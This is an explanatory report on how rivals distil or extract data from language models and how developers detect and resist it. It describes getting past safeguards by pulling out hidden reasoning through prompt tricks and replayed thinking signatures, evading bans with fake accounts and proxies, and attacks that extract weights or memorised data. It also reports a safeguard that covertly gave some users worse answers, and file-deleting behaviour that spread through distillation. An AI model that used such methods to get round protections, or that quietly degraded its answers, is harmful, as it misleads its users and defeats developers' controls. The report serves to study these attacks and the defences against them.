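A developer that protects every copy of its training data may still release some of it inside the model. In *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models* (2025), Barbero and colleagues recovered data from the later stages of training, when developers use much of the expensive data they commission.

Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, in which a special marker opens the user's turn. Researchers gave a model only the opening of that format, without a question. The model wrote both a user's question and an answer, and the result often closely resembled a training example. By repeating this many times, the researchers produced a whole dataset. They could compare the results from one model, OLMo 2, with the originals because its training data is public.

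Few of the matches were word for word. For example, a generated maths problem might have the same structure as the original but different numbers. When the researchers compared meaning instead of exact wording, they found at least ten times as many matches. They also trained a fresh model on the recovered data, and it achieved a meaningful part of the original model's performance. So a rival may get much of the value of commissioned data without seeing the files.

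This method is easiest with open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls the format, whereas the interface to a closed model normally adds the markers itself. Closed models can still reproduce text. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word after the researchers worked around its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4%. A private rubric would probably be harder to extract than a famous book, which appears on the web many times. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates from the training data and blocking long verbatim passages, but a filter that looks for exact copies would miss the maths problem with new numbers.

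## How much can rivals copy through a model's public interface?

A rival that can't access a developer's weights, methods or data files can still distil the developer's model by training another model on its answers. Developers routinely distil their own large, expensive models into small, cheap ones. How much a rival gains from distillation depends on what the interface returns and how good the rival's own model already is.

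### The original method

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, all then at Google, named distillation and gave it its standard form in 2015. A large model, the teacher, helps train a smaller one, the student. A student learning to read handwritten digits would normally get only the correct label for each picture, such as 7. The teacher instead gives a probability for every digit, perhaps 95% for a 7, 4% for a 1 and almost nothing for an 8, so the student also learns that this particular 7 looks a little like a 1.

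The method first evens out the probabilities so that the small ones count for more. If the teacher gives option i a raw score zᵢ, its probability at "temperature" T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T brings them closer together. The student computes its own probabilities qᵢ at the same temperature, and training reduces the loss

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

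which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The researchers usually added a second term for the correct label.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a large network made 67 errors on a standard set of 10,000 handwritten test digits. A small network made 146 errors with ordinary training, but only 74 when trained by distillation, which taught it to match the large network's output probabilities. When the small network was distilled without any 3s in its training images, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after a correction for its tendency to rate them as unlikely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

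### When the rival sees only text

A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at every step, so the full 2015 method needs about 100,000 probabilities per token. A closed model's interface normally returns only the chosen token, sometimes with the probabilities of a few alternatives. A rival can still train its student to predict the returned tokens, using a loss at each step of −log q for the token the teacher picked.

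If the teacher picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, this loss equals the original one (at T = 1) when averaged over many answers to the same question. One answer is therefore a noisy sample of the information in the full probabilities, and a rival can compensate for the noise by collecting more answers. Text also has the practical advantage that the student can split words into tokens differently from the teacher.

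The simplest way for a rival to use a model's text output is to fine-tune its own model on the answers. For example, it can send the stronger model a large set of programming problems, discard the solutions that fail a test, and train on the rest. This training data doesn't include the reasoning that led to the solutions.

Reasoning traces are more useful for distillation than final answers alone because they show the teacher model trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again. Developers of closed models therefore tend to hide the traces or show only a summary. According to Interconnects, an AI newsletter, Google probably stopped showing Gemini's traces because it feared distillation.

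A rival can also use the stronger model as a grader in reinforcement learning. The rival's model, the student, makes several attempts at a task, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Work such as a legal memo needs a judge because a program can't check it the way it can check the answer to a maths problem. Each grade is only a few tokens long, but training on grades corrects the student's own mistakes, which training on a fixed set of perfect answers can't do. The student may become better than its grader at some tasks, since recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* lists such grading data among the things DeepSeek allegedly collected from Claude.

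### Recovering the real weights

Distillation produces new weights that behave like the original ones. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a public interface could also leak a small part of the original weights.

The last step of a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. If h is 2,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the lists of scores can vary in only 2,000 independent directions. An attacker who collects somewhat more than h complete lists can find h by counting those directions. The attacker can also reconstruct the matrix, up to a change of coordinates that the scores don't determine.

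OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only the top few tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers could work out all the scores by pushing different tokens to the top in turn. They recovered the last matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000 to recover. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI, for instance, stopped the bonuses from affecting the probabilities it returned.

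The attack couldn't recover the earlier layers, which hold most of a model's weights. For a trillion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension h of 10,000, the last matrix would contain a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total. Rivals therefore have to distil a model if they want a working one through an interface.

### The September 2026 advisory

US developers began to accuse Chinese laboratories in detail in February 2026. According to Just Security, an online law journal, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' answers. That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

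The US government followed on 8 September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA (its electronic intelligence agency), CISA (its civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI. The advisory accuses six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024.

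| Company | When | US models it allegedly copied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude (including Fable 5), GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and several versions of GPT-5 |
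| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

According to the agencies, the companies sent requests to the developers' interfaces directly, through cloud companies and through aggregators. Aggregators resell access to many models and strip out information about who is asking. The companies also used "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that get around the developers' ban on customers in China. If a developer blocked one route, software switched to another automatically. The companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among their engineers.

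The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies were cautious about Beijing's role. They wrote that the campaigns probably had the Chinese government's "awareness", a much weaker claim than saying it directed them.

### Models that came out after R1

The agencies claim that DeepSeek used the twelve listed models to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out later, so they can't have helped to train the original R1. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

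The agencies may have had later versions in mind, because DeepSeek kept using the names V3 and R1. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. DeepSeek could have trained the May version of R1 on outputs from Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews, and V3.2 on outputs from Sonnet 4.5. However, the advisory dates R1 to early 2025 and doesn't specify any later version. It also says DeepSeek collected this data only until mid-2025, before Sonnet 4.5 existed, so either the period or the list must be wrong.

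NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the final training run of the original V3, the model that made DeepSeek famous, so of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps their smaller versions could have contributed. DeepSeek may well have distilled those, but the other models on the list don't support the agencies' claim about V3.

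### How Anthropic's counts reach 190 million

The largest published counts of copying come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic gives no total, but its figures for five companies add up to about 190 million exchanges, each consisting of one request to Claude and the reply.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
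| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic's earlier counts were smaller. In February it attributed 16 million exchanges to three companies, and in June it attributed 28.8 million exchanges made between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the US think tank SCSP. The June count overlaps with the September one, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

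Only Anthropic can see this traffic, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Its account is detailed, though, and some of the details seem unlikely to be invented. For example, Moonshot allegedly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of those answers for training. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to MiniMax's own.

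Much of the effort went into getting Claude's hidden reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, then scaled up the few that worked. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited the "thinking signature" that Claude's interface returns in place of the raw reasoning so that Claude can resume that reasoning later in the conversation. They saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

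Not every exchange became a training example. Most of Zhipu's exchanges were requests to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its own training systems. A single coding task can take dozens of exchanges.

### How much data is that?

Anthropic doesn't say how long the exchanges were, but if they averaged 2,000 tokens, the five companies' 190 million exchanges would contain 380 billion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 100 times as many. The exchanges would therefore have been too few to replace ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns language and facts from a huge amount of text.

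Developers use distilled data mostly in the later stages of training, which need far less data than the earlier ones. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, and Alibaba's count of exchanges is more than 180 times that. Even if only one exchange in a hundred was good enough to keep, Alibaba would have had 1.5 million examples.

The data is also cheap. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 380 billion tokens would cost $9.5 million, or less with stolen access keys. The real number of tokens could easily be ten times higher because coding agents send long files back and forth, but much of that text would be repetition.

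### What the companies and Beijing say

None of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web's request for comment. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek had said that it didn't deliberately train on answers from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages it used contained many of them. This is plausible, since such text was common on the web by 2024, but it doesn't address what DeepSeek did in 2026.

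In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, claimed that Moonshot had drawn on Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied sarcastically that the company must have set a Guinness record by building a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

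Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June, but US export controls forced it to withdraw the model from 12 June to 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in October 2026. Moonshot therefore had access for at most about 18 days. Nobody could train a leading model from scratch in that time, but a company could collect answers and add a last round of fine-tuning, which would be enough for the US accusation to be true. Still, it is odd that Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus but not Fable.

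The Chinese government has replied several times. In July the commerce ministry accused the US of politicising technology and inventing grounds for sanctions. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while also arguing that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's introduction to a translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. After the advisory, the ministry called the accusations groundless, threatened countermeasures and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears.

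*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted the researcher Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime, where Tian used to run a research institute, of buying transcripts of Claude's conversations.

Some American companies share part of China's view. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised copying, according to Caixin Global (2026). Anthropic and the US agencies also accept that distillation is a normal technique. The dispute is about fake accounts and broken terms of use, and the Chinese government has said little about either in its replies.

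### Experiments on smaller models

Early experiments suggested that training a model on a rival's answers achieves little. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the copies hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge and coding, and some got worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. Starting from a better base model helped much more than training on more answers.

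Reasoning traces worked much better. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with traces and answers from Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. On a 30-question US mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers also made it reason for longer. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so Qwen had presumably learned most of it already, and the traces trained it to work through problems at length.

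DeepSeek made a more direct comparison when it published R1. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on examples written by R1. On the same competition, the first scored 47% and the second 73%, close to the 80% scored by R1, which has about twenty times as many parameters. For a small model, training on a stronger model's outputs clearly worked better than reinforcement learning alone. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could read its full reasoning traces, which customers of a closed model can get only by using prompts designed to extract them.

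A stronger model's outputs don't always make better training data. OpenThoughts, a 2025 project, found that models trained on outputs from QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, learned more than models trained on outputs from R1, even though R1 itself scored higher on tests.

A student model can also be too small to make full use of its teacher's answers. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested this with a scaffold as the teacher. A scaffold is a program that calls a model several times and combines the results. Researchers trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on the scaffold's work, and it performed worse than the scaffold however they adjusted the data or the length of training. More calls, up to 85 per problem, nearly always improved the scaffold but not the student. A student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the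 scaffold. So a rival may need a better model of its own before it can benefit from better answers.

### Habits and safeguards

A model trained on another model's outputs picks up some of its habits more easily than others. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 examples of Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling simulated airline and retail customers. One measure of similarity between the two models, based on which steps depended on which earlier ones, rose by 0.27, reaching 0.99 out of 1. Two other measures rose by only 0.05 and 0.08. All three measure how similarly the models behave, not whether the Qwen model became as good at the job.

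Copying a model can also transfer unsafe behavior. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students learned from an agent that tended to delete files. An 8-billion-parameter student trained by a teacher of the same size deleted files in 35.5% of tests, compared with 1.2% without that training. The rate ranged from 9% to 60% across training runs. Students of 14 and 32 billion parameters also acquired the tendency.

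Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards against misuse don't transfer to a distilled model, which fits with how distillation works. A rival that asks Claude for help with code collects training data with few examples of Claude refusing to help build a weapon. Some of the safeguards are also separate programs that monitor the conversation, and the distilled model can't learn those from Claude's answers. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distilled models gained dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the training data contained little about either subject, but it doesn't say how large the gains were.

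### How much of Chinese progress is copying?

The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on it. Kratsios was more restrained in an April memo, writing that copying doesn't reproduce the full capabilities of US models but lets companies sell similar ones at a lower price, as reported in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Sceptics quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to a lack of evidence that Moonshot had used distillation to build K3, and some highlighted the model's technical innovations.

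SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real progress, and warns that test scores alone can't separate their work from the effects of distillation. Separating the two would require training the same large model twice, with and without the copied data. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model. The experiments on smaller models make it plausible that distillation helps a lot with mathematics, coding and tool use, where traces are most useful. But those experiments all started from a capable base model, which distillation through an interface can't supply.

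The companies' behaviour also suggests that the data they collect is useful. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and when Anthropic banned one group of its accounts, Alibaba moved to another. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic had shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The gain could still be small, because everything Anthropic counted cost roughly $10 million, and even a modest improvement would be worth that.

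## Can developers block copying of outputs or prove it afterwards?

A rival can train on any answer it can buy, so a developer that sells access to its model can't rule out distillation. The developer can refuse customers it suspects of copying, make the model's answers less useful for training, or gather evidence for a later dispute. These measures also affect customers who aren't copying anything.

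### Spotting copiers among the customers

Developers can rarely detect copying from a single request. Anthropic describes a typical copier's request, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as many honest customers might. The request becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at one skill, arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are further clues. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise developers to compare each account's use with its subscription, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can.

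Copiers can spread their requests across many accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed its copying with unrelated requests. With only 40 requests per account, a network of that size could collect about 800,000 examples, as many as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

Detectors also make mistakes, and honest customers greatly outnumber copiers. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million accounts belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 copiers and almost 10,000 honest customers. The developer would need a second check before banning anyone.

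Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes copiers exploited most. A student or a two-person start-up may find it harder than a large company to prove who they are. The checks also don't stop a copier from buying access through someone who has passed them.

To look for patterns, developers also need records of what customers asked. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 unless it expressly authorises an exception, according to its *Release notes*. Retention rules can put off honest users. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because it would have had to leave its secret questions on Anthropic's servers.

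### No single seller sees the whole campaign

A developer knows most about the customers who buy from it directly. It can't read the questions customers send through Amazon's Bedrock. A reseller may send thousands of people's questions through one access key, so a large volume from that key looks normal. Aggregators remove the information about who is asking.

A copier that wants 800,000 answers could buy 200,000 each from the developer, a cloud company, an aggregator and a proxy. Each seller would see a fairly large customer, but none would see the total. The copier can also divide its requests among several developers' models. A developer could make its resellers verify their customers and report suspicious use, but resellers earn money from heavy users, and some businesses choose a cloud company because the developer can't see their data.

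The three agencies therefore recommend that developers, cloud companies and aggregators compare what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, other companies had seen the same copiers on their own platforms.

Such sharing raises an antitrust concern because US law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A list of internet addresses used by fake accounts looks similar to the information they had in mind. An agreement among competitors about which customers to refuse would be much riskier.

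For example, suppose the three leading developers share a blacklist and all ban a start-up that was only comparing their models with its own. The start-up loses access to most of the best models on the same day. Since the developers' terms also forbid customers to build competing models, a court might see the ban as an attempt to shut out a competitor. The developers would face less legal risk if they shared only the evidence, decided separately how to respond, and let customers appeal.

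### Hiding the reasoning

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection a developer gets from showing only summaries of reasoning traces. They trained small models on summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. For Claude and GPT, where they also had full traces, the models trained on summaries performed about as well after reinforcement learning as those trained on full traces.

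Earlier studies tested the student model immediately after distillation, when the summaries still seemed to offer some protection, but a serious competitor would keep training it. The student only needs to learn some ways of solving harder problems from the copied material, because reinforcement learning can then make it solve them reliably. The students in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters and learned only mathematics, so the result may not fully apply to large coding agents.

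A developer could reveal even less, but that would also hurt honest customers. A mathematician who asks for a proof, for example, needs the same steps a copier does. Summaries still make copiers do some extra work, and Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries also help stop a model from revealing passwords it has memorised.

### Locking the conversation

Claude's interface returns its reasoning in encrypted form, but copiers had also got Claude to print that reasoning by changing earlier parts of the conversation before sending it back. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that in autumn 2026 the interface began returning an error if the encrypted reasoning came back with different instructions, tools or messages.

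The rule covers every API account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On several slightly older models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts. On some models, a block works only in the account that produced it or a linked account, so a banned copier can't easily move its collected blocks to a new account. Anthropic's *Migration guide* adds that since Fable 5.1, a block works only with the model that produced it or a newer one. This stops a copier from passing a strong model's reasoning to a weaker model with fewer safeguards.

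Honest programmers also edit conversations, whether to save money by shortening old messages, to insert reminders, or to change the available tools halfway through a task. They now have to rewrite the software that makes these edits or let the interface discard the reasoning, which can make Claude produce many more tokens. But the check doesn't require knowing who the customer is, so it also works for access sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

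A related flaw at OpenAI let researchers move reasoning traces between its models, according to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026).

### Giving suspected copiers worse answers

If a developer openly refuses a copier's requests, the copier knows to try another account. The developer can avoid alerting the copier by secretly weakening its answers instead, which may also spoil the copier's training data. But this misleads any honest customer whom the developer has flagged by mistake.

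When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included a safeguard, invisible to users, that made the model less helpful to people building leading language models. According to the system card, Anthropic's document on the model's safety, the safeguard used methods such as altering these people's requests or steering the model's internal calculations (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The model's safeguards against distillation, hacking and biological misuse were visible to users.

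Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers were furious within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior". Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", then revised the system card to describe a safeguard that hands such requests to an Opus model, in the same open way as its other safeguards.

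Three months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. This may not work, because the agencies themselves report that Chinese companies have sophisticated quality checks for detecting countermeasures. A copier can also test answers automatically and discard the bad ones. An honest customer who asks for code and trusts the result is less likely to notice a flaw.

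Anthropic appears to have used a milder trick before. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's leaked source code showed Anthropic's interface silently adding descriptions of fake tools to some sessions.

### Antidistillation sampling

A developer can also try to have its model give answers that people can use but other models learn little from. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025). The developer doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy.

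The method changes how the teacher picks each token. It normally picks token x with a probability p(x), adjusted by the temperature T. Antidistillation sampling picks it with a probability proportional to

exp(log p(x)/T + λΔ(x))

where Δ(x) estimates how much the proxy would suffer from training on that token, and λ sets the strength of the defence. To estimate Δ(x), the developer makes a copy of the proxy and shifts its weights by a small step ε in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. It then compares the two:

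Δ(x) = [log s′(x) − log s(x)]/ε

Here s is the original proxy's probability for the token and s′ is the damaged copy's. If s′ is higher than s, training on that token probably makes a student worse.

Suppose that at T = 1 the teacher would pick one word 60% of the time and another 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the first word and 0.7 for the second, the second word's odds relative to the first roughly double, and the teacher picks it 57% of the time instead of 40%. A reader may not notice, because both words are reasonable, but thousands of such choices can make the text poor training material.

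Savani and colleagues tested this on grade-school mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a student from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher still got 70% of the problems right, but the student did worse after training on the teacher's answers than before. When they instead made the teacher's choices more random, its accuracy had to drop to 20% before the student did that badly.

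Later studies showed that this protection is fairly easy to overcome. Libon and colleagues reported that it lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20% and the student's by 40%. Basic clean-up of the collected answers recovered much of the student's loss. At the three weakest settings, a copier that made twice as many requests recovered almost all of it. The developer can't simply prevent this by capping requests, because honest customers also have to ask again when they get a wrong answer.

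*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that student models that gave more weight to the most useful answers scored about 50% higher than ordinary students against the same defences. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning completely closed the gap when the defence was weak or moderate. At the strongest setting the gap remained, but the teacher model lost 86% of its own performance. They think customers wouldn't accept even a 10% loss, and most would probably switch to a competitor.

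The method also slows the teacher down. Allouah and colleagues measured 2.9 times the normal running time, compared with 1.6 times for a method of their own. Some of the answers it produces are hard to read. One answer in their paper starts to solve a problem about a spaceship and then repeats the word "raiding" over and over.

Researchers have proposed several alternatives. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the model's reasoning after it is produced, and reports that student models then scored about 10% on a hard multiple-choice test, close to guessing. But Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can badly reduce the quality of the reasoning. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the text, and an older paraphrasing program couldn't undo the damage to the student model. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared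 several defences, but only against copiers who took no countermeasures, so it describes its results as upper bounds on the defences' effectiveness. These methods may make copying somewhat more expensive, but none looks ready for a product whose customers pay for good answers.

### Watermarks that survive training

A developer that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers can't see but someone with a secret key can detect. In one common design, the key and the last few tokens determine a number between 0 and 1 for every possible next token. The model then picks the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where R is the token's number and p is its usual probability. If the choice is between "big" and "large" and both are equally likely, the model picks the one with the higher number.

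The numbers look random to anyone without the key, so each token still appears as often as it normally would. Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the text contains too many high ones. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version, built at Meta, that adds at most 0.3% to the time for choosing tokens. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people noticed no difference in quality. Watermarks therefore have little effect on honest users. They are weakest where the model has few plausible tokens to choose from, as in much of mathematics, because the key then has little influence on the choice.

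A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, developed a test in *Watermark Basins* that detects this trace using only the suspected model's answers. They note that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026, so similar tests could soon matter in real disputes.

The test collects answers from the suspect model and measures how they would change the weights of a small reference model. It does the same for the teacher's text under the real key and under many decoy keys never used for customers. After removing what ordinary models have in common, it ranks the keys by how well they match the suspect. If the suspect did not copy the teacher, the real key should be no more likely to rank first than any decoy. With 999 decoys, its chance of ranking first by luck is one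 in 1,000, so the false-positive rate is 0.1%.

At that rate, Chang and colleagues detected 79% of 1,200 distilled students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The pattern was still detectable after the student was compressed and after further reinforcement learning, but additional training on unmarked text made it harder to detect.

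A positive result could still be doubted for several reasons. The 0.1% false-alarm rate is an average over randomly chosen keys, and the worst keys caused false alarms far more often. Even at that average rate, a developer that tested 1,000 innocent models would expect to accuse one of them wrongly. The developer also normally holds the key and could secretly try several until one matched, so a court would probably want it to have deposited its key with a third party before the dispute.

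A true watermark match proves only that the model learned from the developer's text. That text could have been collected through fake accounts, or it could have come from public web pages full of chatbot answers, as DeepSeek said of R1. Account records can show who collected the answers. Anthropic traced one campaign through request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

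### Fingerprints and family resemblance

A developer that accepts a small loss of output quality can leave a stronger mark in models trained on its outputs. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" ones, and makes the developer's model (the teacher) more likely to choose green. The method uses a proxy model to estimate which green tokens a model trained on the text (the student) is likely to learn, so it can change the text mainly where the student will pick up the change.

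To test a suspect, the developer measures how often it picks green tokens. If a fraction γ of all tokens is green, and the suspect picks green a fraction g of the time over n prompts, the probability of such a result from an innocent model is at most

exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

If half of all tokens are green and the suspect picks green 52% of the time, the bound is 45% with 1,000 prompts, which is too high to be useful, and 0.03% with 10,000. At the same teacher accuracy on mathematics problems, the method gave a bound of 1%, compared with 9% for simply favouring all green tokens, but 1% is still rather weak evidence for an accusation of copying.

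Other tests look for resemblance between a suspect model and the original, without needing a watermark. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect resembled. They caught every distilled suspect at a 2% false-positive rate, but the study was small and covered only one teacher and one kind of student. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a stricter test for models built directly on someone's open weights. It relies on models retaining recent training examples better than early ones. If a suspect's text reflects the order in which the original developer shuffled the training data, the match is unlikely to be chance.

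Two models can resemble each other even if neither was trained on the other's outputs, because models from different companies often learn from the same web pages. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) lists similarity between independently developed models as a source of false positives. A model calling itself by a competitor's name doesn't prove copying either. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. It may have learned that from Claude's answers, but the web also contains many conversations in which Claude gives its name.

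### Is distillation illegal?

Distilling your own model, or one whose licence allows it, is legal. In May 2026, the law firm Beck Reed Riden found no published US decision that directly addressed distilling other models.

The simplest claim is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic has similar restrictions. But someone who buys a finished set of answers from a proxy may never have accepted those terms, and a US judgment is hard to enforce against a company in China. A copier could also cite *X Corp. v. Bright Data* and argue that the terms create a private copyright over text the developer doesn't own. The developer could reply that it sells its answers to customers who accept conditions, whereas X's posts were public. If the copier used fake accounts, the developer may also have a claim for fraud.

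Copyright is unlikely to help developers in the US, because a model's answer normally has no human author. OpenAI's terms also give customers any rights the company has in the answers.

A developer could also argue that distillation takes its trade secrets. Its weights are secret, but it sells the answers, and studying a product you have bought is usually lawful reverse engineering. The law firm Beck Reed Riden thinks a court could still side with the developer by following *Compulife*, a case about insurance quotes in which the court stressed that "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". The comparison isn't perfect, because Compulife's competitors rebuilt part of a secret database, while a distiller ends up with new weights that only behave like the developer's.

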